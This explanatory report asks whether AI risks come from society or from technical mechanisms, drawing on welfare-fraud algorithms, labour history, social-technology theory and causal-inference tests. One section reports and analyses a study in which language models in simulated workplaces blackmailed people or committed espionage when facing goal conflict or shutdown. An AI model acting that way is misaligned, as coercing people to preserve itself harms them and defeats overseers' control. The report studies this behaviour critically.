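# Technical risks of AI that are not inherited from society, and how to tell them apart from social ones

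## What does it mean for an AI risk to be inherited from society?

An AI risk is a way an artificial intelligence system may cause harm, such as by treating people unfairly or acting against its developers' intentions. Many scholars explain these risks by the society around the system. People keep the records it learns from and institutions decide what it is for, so in their view its failures repeat, in a new form, those of the people and institutions. This report calls this view the inheritance thesis. The opposing view is that some AI risks come from technical mechanisms, meaning processes in a system's training, architecture or computation, and that no earlier social arrangement explains these risks.

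The disagreement affects how a city responds to unfair results. The city will retrain its caseworkers if it traces the results to them, or change the cut-off if it decides that was badly chosen.

Social inheritance happens when a pattern passes into an AI system from a society's decision structures, or from the people who work in them. Decision structures are the established ways a society makes and enforces choices, such as markets, bureaucracies, chains of command and eligibility rules.

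### How a model learns

A programmer who writes ordinary software spells out the rules. In machine learning, developers supply examples instead, and a training procedure finds a rule that fits them. In supervised learning, the simplest version, each example has features x, which are facts about a case, and a label y, which is the answer the model should give. Training looks for a function f whose guess f(x) is close to y. Developers define "close" with a loss function J, whose value grows as the guess gets worse. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes training as minimising the average of J(f(x), y) over a distribution P̂. The hat marks this as the distribution of the examples the developers have, which may differ from the cases the model will meet later. The quantity that training minimises (or, in other methods, maximises)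 is called the objective.

Today's large models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a weight, and training adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such models in stages. In pretraining, a model works through billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict text, so the text itself serves as the labels. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. One method is supervised fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and receives rewards for desirable ones and penalties for undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human preferences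 or on a check of whether a piece of mathematics or code is correct. Finally, developers combine the model with other software and deploy the resulting system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that contains several models.

### Four routes from old decisions into a new system

Imagine a city that receives 10,000 welfare claims a year and has the staff to investigate 700 of them. Its data scientists train a model on the city's 4,000 files from past investigations. The model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1, and investigators start with the highest scores.

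The case is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check, trained it on 3,400 past investigations and ran it on live welfare applications in 2023 before abandoning it, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The city's files cover only the claims that someone chose to investigate. If caseworkers looked hard at market traders and seldom at office clerks, the files contain many mistakes by traders and few by clerks, whatever the true rates. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which the outcomes anyone can observe depend on past decisions. Lists of offenders have the same defect. *From Prediction to Explainable Provider Behavior Profiles for Fraud, Waste, and Abuse* (2026) compares profiles of American health-care providers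 with official lists of providers who lost their standing, and warns that the lists include only the misconduct that enforcers had the capacity to find. A provider missing from the lists may still have committed misconduct.

Past decisions can also change the outcomes themselves. Suppose the city's caseworkers used to telephone claimants with complicated rent arrangements and help them correct their forms, so the files show few errors in those claims. A model trained on the files will rate complicated rent as low-risk, the city will stop telephoning, and the errors will come back. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency. For a claim with features X, the city wants the expected value of Y(0), the outcome if nobody steps in, but its files give the expected value of Y, the recorded outcome. One remedy is to train only on claims that got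 no telephone call. That works if X includes every relevant factor that caseworkers used to decide whom to call, and if some claims of every kind went without a call.

Analysts now give this work to language models, which makes the problem easier to miss. Zhang and Coston asked eleven models to write predictive code for child-welfare, healthcare and employment tasks. Without a hint in the prompt, the six older models never accounted for decision dependency, the way past decisions shape the data, in the child-welfare and healthcare tasks. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99–100%. The models could therefore write the correct code, but mostly did not unless the prompt explained the dependency.

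In the invented city, a file has the label "unjustified claim" because an official wrote it. If officials treat a missing bank statement as fraud in one neighbourhood and as forgetfulness in another, the model learns to make the same distinction. Amsterdam admitted that its own labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

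A model can score very well against labels of this kind. In one task in *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on company data, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who stole orders. It counted a courier as a thief if the company's risk engine had deactivated that courier earlier or if staff had confirmed a theft. Its best result was an AUC of 0.932, which means that it would rank a labelled thief above a labelled non-thief about 93 times in 100. The figure measures agreement with past enforcement, and how well it measures theft is another matter. Astra's own note described the labels as proxies. (One version of the prompt recommended those labels, so the episode is no proof that the model picks poor labels unprompted.)

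A training procedure cannot minimise "spend public money properly and leave honest people alone", so the city has to choose a measurable objective. The model could predict whether a claim contains any error, or how many euros the city stands to lose. If the city picks euros, large families rank higher simply because their benefits are larger. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), based on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, shows how much discretion goes into such choices and how often people who judge the finished model take them for granted.

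The best-known example is an American healthcare algorithm that predicted spending as a proxy for medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. *How to be fair?* (2024) classifies this case as label bias, which is also reasonable because choosing the target determines the label. The two routes overlap here, and which one the case is assigned to matters little.

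**The procedure.** The effect of a score depends on what people do with it. If a high score in the invented city leads to a letter asking for a missing document, a claimant flagged by mistake only has to reply. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Amsterdam also put several people between the score and the decision. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry on Smart Check in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision. Suppose the invented city starts with the same arrangement, but a manager short of staff drops the initial check. The model is unchanged, but more people now face a full investigation by mistake. The results of those investigations go into next year's files, so the procedure also affects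 the record.

Language models can inherit risks from society by the same routes. People wrote the pretraining text, human raters judge the outputs, a company chooses what to reward, and the product determines who relies on the answers. Human labels have much less influence when a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, though someone still chose the problems.

### Origin, mechanism and responsibility

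Danks and London (2017) complained in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that public discussion of algorithmic bias lumps together different types, sources and impacts. People do much the same with AI risk in general. They ask where a pattern came from, what process produces the harm, and who is responsible for it or able to fix it, and they often treat an answer to one question as an answer to all three.

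Suppose that honest claimants in the invented city's harbour district face investigation twice as often as honest claimants elsewhere. The origin may lie with caseworkers who distrusted the district twenty years ago, but the mechanism could still be any of several. The model may put weight on the number of past addresses, and harbour tenants move often. The files may contain too few harbour claims for the model to learn from, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. Or a single formula may cover two populations for whom the same facts mean different things, which they call aggregation bias. Responsibility may lie with the head of social affairs, who can switch the model off now, rather than with the caseworkers, who have retired.

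How to fix a model depends heavily on what caused the problem. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves because it had lacked data. The other has a model that rates women as unsuitable for jobs. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve because it learned from skewed human ratings, and the new records contain more of the same.

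A biased result also doesn't show where the bias came from. Amsterdam checked its caseworkers as well as its model and found that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model, Smart Check, was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. If the model had simply copied the caseworkers' mistakes, its errors should have leaned the same way, so the slogan "bias in, bias out" does not explain the reversal. Caseworkers' prejudice could still have entered through the training labels, which came from the outcomes of earlier investigations, without showing up in a later comparison of who got flagged.

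After the data scientists reweighted the training data, the model's errors evened out in testing, but bias reappeared in the live pilot, this time mostly against women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports found it hard to tell why the model's performance had worsened. The alderman Rutger Groot Wassink still ended the pilot in November 2023, which he had the authority to do without a settled explanation of the errors.

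Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that preventing discrimination means addressing its deeper causes rather than applying some optimisation afterwards. This may well be good advice for a government, but it does not show that the deeper causes fully explain how the model came to discriminate. Similarly, a technical explanation would not excuse the officials who deployed the model.

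Biologists have long divided explanations in this way. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* page on machine behaviour adapts the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour, which ask what mechanism produces it, how it develops, what function it serves and how it evolved. The page includes past human decisions in a machine's history. A history of welfare policing need not conflict with an account of a model's weights, just as an explanation of why a bird species came to sing does not conflict with an explanation of the muscles it sings with.

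### Two readings of "cannot be reduced"

The dispute is over what explains AI's failures. Everyone involved can accept that people collect the data, write the training code and sell the product. Similarly, an engineer can attribute a bridge's collapse to metal fatigue without denying that people built the bridge.

The claim that a risk cannot be reduced to social causes can be read in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a full explanation of the risk must cite some technical fact, though it may need to cite social facts too. In the strong sense, the risk would arise under any social arrangement.

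The weak reading is easier to satisfy than it may sound. The Amsterdam pilot was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but it mostly increased them. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off score of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The invented city would have the same kind of mismatch if half of its old files contained a serious error but only 7 in 100 incoming claims did.

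- Among the files, that score means odds of 56 to 44 that something is wrong, or about 1.27 to 1. Since the files start at even odds, the factor of 1.27 is all that the claim's features contribute.
- Among incoming claims, the starting odds are 7 to 93. Multiply by 1.27 and the result is a probability just under 9%.

The city thinks it is investigating people who have more likely than not made a serious error. At the cut-off, the real chance is about one in eleven. (The sum assumes that the score was accurate on the old files, and that sound and faulty claims each look the same in the files as in the post.)

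This example has social causes too. Half the files are faulty because caseworkers had picked out suspicious claims, and a person set the cut-off. The risk is therefore mixed, meaning that it needs both a technical mechanism and a social condition. But nobody could predict the excess investigations from the caseworkers' habits without also knowing how the score depends on the share of faulty cases in training. The city could also remove most of the excess by raising the cut-off, without changing those habits. Lighthouse Reports takes the same view of Amsterdam's excess, though it found the reversed nationality bias less straightforward.

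*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) draws on Friedman and Nissenbaum's older distinction between bias that exists before a system does and two other kinds, technical and emergent, which arise as people design and use the system.

The strong reading is much harder to defend. Its best candidate is probably a mathematical result about fairness. For example, two districts might each have 1,000 claims, with 100 faulty in the first and 200 in the second. If a model catches 80% of the faulty claims in both districts, and half of its flags are correct in both, then in the first district it flags 80 faulty claims and 80 sound ones, so 80 of the 900 honest claimants (9%) come under suspicion. In the second it flags 160 faulty claims and 160 sound ones, so 160 of the 800 honest claimants (20%) do. In any society, a model that wrongly flags some claims and holds the other two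 rates equal will produce this kind of gap between districts with different rates of faulty claims.

The harm depends on social conditions. It arises only when two groups have different rates of faulty claims and an institution investigates people. A city whose districts had equal rates would not face the conflict. Fazelpour and Danks also point out that results of this kind are theorems, which potentially apply to any structured decision-making, whether by humans or machines. A caseworker making the same decisions by hand would face the same conflict, so even this candidate is a poor example of a risk peculiar to AI.

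Most defensible claims about irreducible AI risk are therefore of the weak kind. Showing that a failure depended on a social condition refutes the strong reading but not the weak one. Refuting the weak reading would require a complete explanation of the failure that doesn't mention how the system works.

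## Why do some scholars say AI risks are old social relations in new form?

Scholars who argue that AI risks are inherited from society have come to that view from Marxist history, from political science and statistics, and from the study of crises. They disagree about what an AI system inherits. One version points to how employers organise work, another to how markets and governments summarise the world, and a third to how people bargain and threaten. Each version is easier to assess once it is clear whether it is a claim about origin, mechanism or responsibility.

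### Algorithms as copies of the workplace

In *The Eye of the Master*, the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2023) argues that computer algorithms have always imitated social relations and the organisation of labour "in their own inner structure". He calls this the labour theory of automation, and he rejects the common idea that AI researchers have been imitating the mind or the brain.

The theory starts from the idea that work has to become mechanical before a machine can take it over, which Pasquinelli traces to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). When one person in an eighteenth-century workshop made a whole pin, it was hard to see what a pin machine would do. Once the workshop had split up the job so that one worker only cut wire, a wire-cutting machine was fairly easy to design.

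Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English designer of calculating engines, turned this into a general theory that a machine's design follows the division of labour. He also noticed that dividing a job by skill can make it cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that an article takes two hours of skilled work at 30 pence an hour and eight hours of unskilled work at 10 pence. Giving all ten hours to a skilled worker costs 300 pence, while splitting the job costs 60 plus 80, or 140. By splitting it, the owner also learns exactly how much of each kind of labour to buy. Pasquinelli concludes that any machine built on such a division contains a measure of what workers are worth and a ranking of their skills.

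Karl Marx then added to the theory in *Capital*, where he argued that the social relations of production, meaning the division of labour under the wage system, drive the development of machines, and not the other way around.

The last chapter of Pasquinelli's book, published in e-flux as *The Automation of General Intelligence*, extends his history to neural networks. An assembly line is rather like a simple algorithm, with a rule for what to do when each part arrives. Early computing and rule-based AI also followed if-then rules. But nobody can write such rules for a market or a whole society, because there would be too many. In Pasquinelli's account, similar concerns led researchers to study self-organising systems, and neural networks came out of that work.

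The chapter also links AI to psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron in the 1950s, drew on theories of how brains change with experience and on statistical tools that psychologists had taken from mental testing. Pasquinelli therefore describes machine learning as the automation of statistics that people first used to grade one another. On this view, it is unsurprising when AI ranks people along old social lines, because it "ossifies" the hierarchies it came from.

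The theory works best for delivery and taxi platforms. A courier still rides the bicycle, but software now hands out the jobs and tracks the rider, as a dispatcher or foreman once did. Pasquinelli remarks that the robot has replaced the master before replacing the worker. One can identify the job the software took over, list its tasks and find them in the program.

Showing that relations of production shaped the perceptron is much harder. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, credits Pasquinelli with putting the abstractions behind AI in a new context, but objects that the book does not concretely explain how relations of production drove the development of AI. To show that, a historian would have to name a workplace, describe how it divided its tasks, and trace how that division reached the people who designed the algorithm. Kohlbry finds that the book's second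 half mostly offers intellectual history and conceptual resemblance. Resemblance is weak evidence here because a network of simple units that adjust to one another looks like a cooperating workforce, but also like a brain, a market or an ant colony.

Pasquinelli replied within weeks in *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies* (2024). He read the review mainly as a complaint that the book lacked ethnography, which he said was neither its purpose nor its method. He traced the disagreement to a dispute among Marxists over whether to start from labour or from money and commodities. He restated the theory but did not supply the kind of case that Kohlbry had found missing.

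In his reply, Pasquinelli also writes that scholars may use an analogy to form a hypothesis but do not usually build a thesis on one. He recalls Franz Borkenau, who argued in the 1930s that the mechanical thinking of the scientific revolution came directly from the division of labour, and Henryk Grossmann, who criticised Borkenau for leaving out the steps in between. The rule seems good, but it creates some difficulty for Pasquinelli's own last chapter, which describes machine-learning models as "homologous" to industrial machines. The link to psychometrics is better supported, because a historian can check which techniques Rosenblatt borrowed. But that link runs from mental testing to the perceptron, and a further step is needed to connect mental testing to the factory.

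Gary Hall objects that the theory decides too much in advance. Hall's *30-Second Book Review No.3* is a satire written as a chatbot prompt, and one of its instructions is to "foreclose the question of the politics of artificial intelligence in advance" by adopting a nineteenth-century theory of labour. Hall wants to leave open the possibility that algorithms raise questions that the old ideas of labour and politics can't address. The same objection applies to explanation, because if every machine is by definition a crystallised labour process, nothing found inside a particular machine can change that conclusion.

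Much of the labour theory is plausible as a history of AI's origins. The phrase about "inner structure" makes it a claim about how AI works as well, which needs separate evidence. On remedies, Pasquinelli thinks the organisation of labour has to change first, and he doubts that hard-coding ethical rules into AI would achieve much.

If Pasquinelli's theory is right, new AI techniques should appear after people have reorganised the work in question. A technique that came out of pure mathematics, with no such workplace behind it, would count against this historical claim. The errors of the resulting systems should also follow existing hierarchies, and errors that run against them would count against the rest of the theory. Amsterdam's welfare model is an awkward case, because the errors of its first version leaned the opposite way from the caseworkers'. Pasquinelli could reply that the hierarchy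 that matters is the one between the welfare office and its claimants, and that the model left it in place. That is true, but the theory then no longer predicts which claimants will suffer.

### Large models as relatives of markets and bureaucracies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, writing with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, group large models with print, libraries, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. These all let people use information that others have gathered, usually by condensing it.

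A price is the standard example. When the price of wheat doubles, a baker knows to use less of it without having to know whether the cause was a drought or a war. Census categories and gross domestic product figures work the same way. All of these summaries are lossy, meaning they discard detail that nobody can recover from them.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) call such summaries coarse-grainings, a term from complexity science for simplified representations that try to keep the important features of something complicated. Macaque monkeys form them too. They signal submission to one another, and the signals add up to a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no macaque has to remember every fight.

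Choosing what to leave out can make some people richer and others poorer. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into a poor batch to lift it into a better grade. Farmers felt they were losing money to the elevator owners but had difficulty explaining how a technical-looking grading system caused the loss.

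On this account, a language model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Shalizi explains the statistics in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), a blog post about the *Science* article. Pretraining adjusts a model to make the text it learns from as probable as possible. The log likelihood measures this, and on average it is highest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

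For example, suppose that in a collection of old business letters, "Sir" follows "Dear" 70% of the time and "Madam" follows it the other 30%.

- A model that gives those same probabilities scores 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or about −0.61 per letter.
- A model that exaggerates, with 90% and 10%, scores about −0.76.
- A model that treats the two alike, with 50% each, scores about −0.69.

Training passes social imbalances to a model very directly, because the objective rewards the model for reproducing whatever proportions appear in the text people wrote. A model that copies an imbalance therefore scores higher than an even-handed one.

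A prompt then picks out part of that text, and the model's answer is a sample of what tends to follow words like the user's. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is therefore dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Farrell and colleagues conclude that thinking of these models as agents is a mistake and that more data and computing power will not make them agents, though they allow that some other kind of AI might be one someday. Shalizi is blunter, and compares worrying about uncontrollable language models to having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

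The risks that follow are mostly familiar. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and officials have responded by doctoring them. Farrell and Shalizi expect the same contest to continue if the leaders start to rely on reports from language models, because officials can have their staff write documents tailored to the model. They also expect power to shift, but decline to guess whether senior officials or their subordinates will gain.

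Farrell and Shalizi concede two points that matter for the inheritance thesis. They accept that AI will create new problems, ease some old ones and worsen others. They also write that some of a neural network's coarse-grainings "may be orthogonal to any human concept", so people might suffer from what a model leaves out and have no words for it.

An economist can say what a price leaves out. If nobody can say what a neural network leaves out, as this second concession implies, then knowing who wrote the text and under what social conditions will not be enough to find out, and someone has to examine the network. Shalizi's post supports this point. He explains that part of the loss comes from smoothing, in which a model treats different-looking contexts as if they were similar. Two models could learn from identical text and smooth it differently, and the people who wrote the text would have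 had no influence on the difference.

Yet Shalizi also writes that the argument does not depend on the details of the models' "innards". For a claim about what kind of thing a language model is, that seems fair. For explaining a particular failure it is a serious limitation. (It also puts him a long way from Pasquinelli, whose theory is about inner structure or it is about very little.)

Hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, is one example. Farrell and colleagues attribute it to language models only sampling text and having no conception of truth or falsity. This may not be the full explanation, but it is a technical one. A card catalogue may contain mistakes, but it does not make up entries for plausible books that nobody has written.

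The social-technology view is therefore mainly about origin (people made everything the models summarise) and power (who gains from the summary). It also includes a general mechanism, compression, from which Farrell and Shalizi predict that a model trained to do well on average will do worse in rare situations, for small groups that seldom appear in its data, and on anything "genuinely novel". A caseworker who meets a strange claim can use it to rethink the rule, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with great confidence. Likewise, a language model that summarises 5,000 letters from the public will probably find the common complaints but may miss the one letter that reports something new.

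Farrell and Shalizi say that a contest between their view and predictions of human-level AI would unfairly favour theirs, because a complex description is by definition more likely to be accurate than a stylised one, so they do not offer their prediction as a test. But some hard evidence now bears on part of it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal language model had shown how solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up under an outside force. Mathematicians had worked on the blow-up question for decades.

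The mathematician Nestor Guillen instead concluded from that week's news that mathematicians should take communal pride in a new idea that comes out of a language model (*Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, 2026). He found support in a related result on fluid flow, announced a day before OpenAI's. Tristan Buckmaster, one of the people behind that result, gave considerable credit to the earlier ideas of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

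The credit does show that the new mathematics had human ancestors, but so does nearly all mathematics. If ancestry is enough to confirm the view, then nothing that a text-trained model does could ever count against it. The claim that such models do badly with novelty is the better claim, because it can be wrong, and in mathematics it now looks wrong, or at least far too broad. (The claim about small groups and unusual welfare cases is untouched by this.)

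Shalizi has a possible reply, since he notes that developers can deliberately train a model towards a distribution different from that of its text, as they do to some extent when human raters reward certain answers. Rewarding correct proofs could do the same for mathematics. But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a model's behaviour depends on how developers trained it as well as on what people wrote. It would count further against the view if a failure appeared and disappeared as developers changed the network but kept the text the same, or if a model consistently pursued one aim across situations where nothing in the text suggests it would.

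### Blackmail as a kind of bargain

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026), Didier Sornette, Sandro Lera and Ke Wu apply the inheritance thesis to misconduct. In a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, many leading language models in simulated workplaces resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage when their goals conflicted or someone threatened to shut them off. Sornette, Lera and Wu deny that this shows anything pathological in the models and think they learned it from ordinary human dealings.

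These scholars start from Alan Fiske's relational models theory, which holds that people everywhere relate to one another in four basic ways. The crew of a small fishing boat, for example, could use any of the four at dinner.

- In communal sharing, people treat the group as a unit. The crew eats from one pot and nobody keeps count.
- In authority ranking, superiors take precedence and owe care and protection in return. The captain eats first, and has to see that the others eat.
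- In equality matching, people keep things even. Everyone gets the same portion, and they take turns cooking.
- In market pricing, people go by ratios such as prices and wages. Each sailor pays for what he takes.

Real relationships mix these models, and people switch between them as circumstances change. Sornette and colleagues argue that a language model learns all four from its training text, along with when people use each. Most everyday writing is cooperative, so the language model is cooperative by default. Post-training on human preferences strengthens this tendency. But in their view, it mainly changes the weight of each pattern and deletes none, so the language model can still use coercion in situations where people have used it.

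They give no formula, but the idea amounts to a weighted mixture:

P(reply | situation) = Σₖ wₖ(situation) × Pₖ(reply | situation)

Here k runs over the patterns of dealing that the model has learned, and wₖ is the weight of each one in the given situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of a coercive reply to an ordinary office email are 1 to 1,000, and that post-training cuts them to 1 to 10,000. A tester would typically need thousands of runs to see one. Now suppose that the model faces a threat to its operation and has a damaging secret it can use, and that this raises the odds 5,000 times, to 1 to 2. The model then threatens someone in one run out of three. Post-training has cut the odds tenfold in every situation, but the model still looks safe only until it faces a situation like this.

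Sornette and colleagues argue that a blackmailer imposes terms, which resembles authority ranking without the duty of care, and names a price for keeping quiet, which is market pricing. They compare blackmail to other deals in which one side has most of the power, such as the ultimatum in a negotiation, the take-it-or-leave-it contract from a monopolist, the debt trap, and the treaty between a strong state and a weak one. They write that these arrangements "differ not in kind but in degree". Histories, contracts and news reports are full of them, so a model trained on such text has learned that people with leverage use their leverage.

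A model could learn hard bargaining and blackmail from text as parts of a continuous range of behaviour, even though most legal systems and most people draw a line between them. A stronger objection is that the same text also records people who pleaded, resigned, told the truth or accepted defeat. Blackmail in the text explains how a model can write a threat, but not yet why it picks the threat over the plea. Sornette and colleagues write that models "instrumentally select locally effective actions" from the strategies they have learned. Selecting what works differs from repeating what is common, and people's writings do not fully account for it, though training that rewards success might.

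They maintain in their article that language models mirror and amplify human patterns "rather than introducing fundamentally novel forms of misbehavior". A few paragraphs earlier, though, they also concede that trying to prohibit a learned strategy may create conflicts in training, and that these conflicts may produce novel, unintended behaviours. A behaviour produced by conflicting training pressures would have a technical mechanism, even if people supplied both pressures.

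Sornette and colleagues regard advanced AI as an amplifier that will speed up conflicts institutions have so far managed by delay, such as those between growth and the environment or between rich and poor. They therefore recommend rules about who controls AI and how fast companies may deploy it, and expect less from efforts to give models good morals. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading algorithms that acted within milliseconds of each other set off extreme swings in share prices. Traders sought profit long before algorithms existed, but with only telephones they could not have reacted to one another that fast. The crash is therefore an example of a mixed risk, and its technical part is the amplification that most worries Sornette and colleagues.

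On blackmail, by contrast, they make a claim about mechanism as well as origin that experiments could test. If they are right, coercion should become more common as the model gains leverage and has fewer other options, roughly following the pattern in human writing about people in the same position. Changes to the training method should affect how often it happens without creating kinds of misconduct that people have never recorded. Coercion or cheating by a system that had learned nothing from people would suggest that such behaviour does not require imitation. So would a large change in a language model's conduct after developers altered its rewards but not its training text, provided the change did more than strengthen or weaken a familiar pattern.

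That proviso is a weak point, because four relational models and their mixtures can describe almost anything. A helpful answer counts as communal sharing, a threat as authority ranking mixed with market pricing, and a strict tit-for-tat as equality matching. Sornette and colleagues propose a disclosure rule under which developers would publish a profile of how strongly each AI model leans towards each of the four ways of relating. Researchers could also use these profiles to test the theory, by drawing them up first and then forecasting which AI models would turn to blackmail under pressure.

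## How can a technical cause be separated from a social one?

Researchers usually test whether something causes a failure by changing it, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure changes too. They can separate social causes from technical ones this way, as long as they can change one without changing the other.

Suppose the invented city wants to know why its model wrongly flags so many honest claimants from the harbour district. The labels may be a cause, because the caseworkers who judged the old files were harsher on the harbour than on other districts. Compression may be another, because engineers deleted most of the model's weights to run it on cheaper machines, and the city now uses this smaller copy. The data scientists still have the full model, and they have a second set of labels from officials who re-read the files without seeing the addresses. They can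 therefore build a full and a compressed version with each set of labels, and test all four on the same claims.

Let s be the social input, with 0 for the re-read labels and 1 for the original ones. Let t be the technical design, with 0 for the full model and 1 for the compressed one. Y(s,t) is the rate of harm for each pair, here the share of honest harbour claimants the model wrongly flags. The figures are invented.

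| | Full model (t = 0) | Compressed model (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read labels (s = 0) | 2% | 6% |
| Original labels (s = 1) | 10% | 30% |

Epidemiologists use the same kind of notation for disease. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines the outcome each person would have if someone intervened to set every risk factor to a chosen value. Researchers can observe only one of these outcomes for each patient, so they have to estimate the rest from other patients. The city can observe every outcome, because it can run all four models on the same claim.

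### Four tests

The removal test checks whether a behaviour remains once a suspected social source is taken away. It follows a definition that *Educational note* traces to the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld in 1957, by which a factor causes a disease if the disease becomes rarer when exposure to the factor falls. When the city replaces the original labels and keeps the compressed model, wrongful flags drop from 30% to 6%, so the labels matter a great deal. The test does not show that the remaining 6% is technical, because the re-read files still cover only claims that somebody once chose to investigate, and that selection is also a social source.

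A removal test can also mislead when it finds no change. If the caseworkers' suspicion reaches the model through both the labels and a field for past warnings, either route might be enough to cause the harm, in which case closing only one would change nothing. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses work by Sander Greenland and James Robins, who distinguish excess cases from etiologic ones. An excess case would not have happened without the exposure. In an etiologic case, the exposure helped cause the harm, even if something else would have caused it anyway. Removal tests count excess cases but can miss etiologic cases that would have happened without the exposure.

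In the variation test, researchers hold the social inputs fixed and change one technical factor. With the original labels, the full model wrongly flags 10% of cases and the compressed model 30%. Both versions learned from the same labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the difference. This is direct evidence of a technically distinct risk. Training usually starts from random weights, so results can vary between runs. The city should therefore train each version several times and check that the gap between versions is larger than the variation between runs.

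The variation test doesn't show how compression causes the harm. As *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* points out, several mechanisms often fit the same effect. The deleted weights may have held most of what the model had learned about small districts. Or compression may have raised everyone's score a little, so that the old cut-off flags more people. If the second explanation is right, flags should have increased all over the city, which the data scientists can check.

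The transfer test checks whether the failure recurs in a different social setting. The city could lend its design to a town with different caseworkers and rules, or to a hospital that ranks patients. If compression triples the errors in all of these places, a purely social explanation would have to rest on something they have in common. They might have something in common, such as a contractor who labelled everyone's data. The test measures something close to what the philosopher James Woodward calls stability. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) describes a causal relationship as stable if it continues to hold when background conditions change. If the failure does not recur, that proves little, because a mixed risk needs a social condition that the new place may lack.

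Finally, the remedy test compares interventions to see which stops the failure. It is the most useful of the four tests to the city, but the least reliable for identifying causes. Raising the cut-off might spare more claimants than new labels or the full model would, even though the cut-off caused neither the skewed labels nor the compression. Similarly, a special diet prevents most of the harm from phenylketonuria, although the disease is caused by an inherited faulty gene and not by diet.

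A remedy that fails can be more informative than one that works. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, adding more records of women did not help, which was good reason to stop attributing the problem to a shortage of data.

### What the two causes do together

The size of the social effect in the city depends on the model. The original labels add 8 percentage points of wrongful flags with the full model and 24 with the compressed one. Similarly, compression adds 4 points with the re-read labels and 20 with the original ones. None of these four figures is more correct than the others.

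They differ because the causes interact, meaning that part of the effect appears only when both are present:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 30 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 16

The rise from the best version to the worst is 28 points. The labels alone produce 8 of them, compression alone produces 4, and the other 16 appear only when both are present.

One possible mechanism is that the labels affect how many honest harbour claimants score near the cut-off, while compression affects how many of those people the model flags. Suppose the original labels raise the number near the cut-off from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, and the full model's errors push 20% of those people over the line, while the compressed model's errors push 60% over. Multiplying the share of people near the cut-off by the share pushed over it gives all four rates in the table.

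Asbestos and smoking are a real example of causes that interact. In a large 1979 study of American insulation workers, smoking raised the risk of lung cancer about tenfold, asbestos raised it about fivefold, and the two together raised it about 53-fold. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* divides that 53 into 1 for the base risk, 10 for smoking, 4 for asbestos and 38 for the interaction.

Whether there is an interaction at all depends on the scale. In the city, the original labels multiply wrongful flags by five whichever model is running, and compression multiplies them by three whichever labels it learned from. On a ratio scale, therefore, the causes do not interact. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* gives an index for each scale, and on both of them a value of 1 means no interaction. For the city they come to:

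- (30 − 2) / (6 + 10 − 2 × 2) = 2.3 on the additive scale
- (2 × 30) / (6 × 10) = 1 on the ratio scale

Studies of asbestos workers show the same difference. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports that asbestos and smoking interacted on the additive scale but not on the ratio scale among British workers. Among Quebec miners and millers, they interacted on neither scale.

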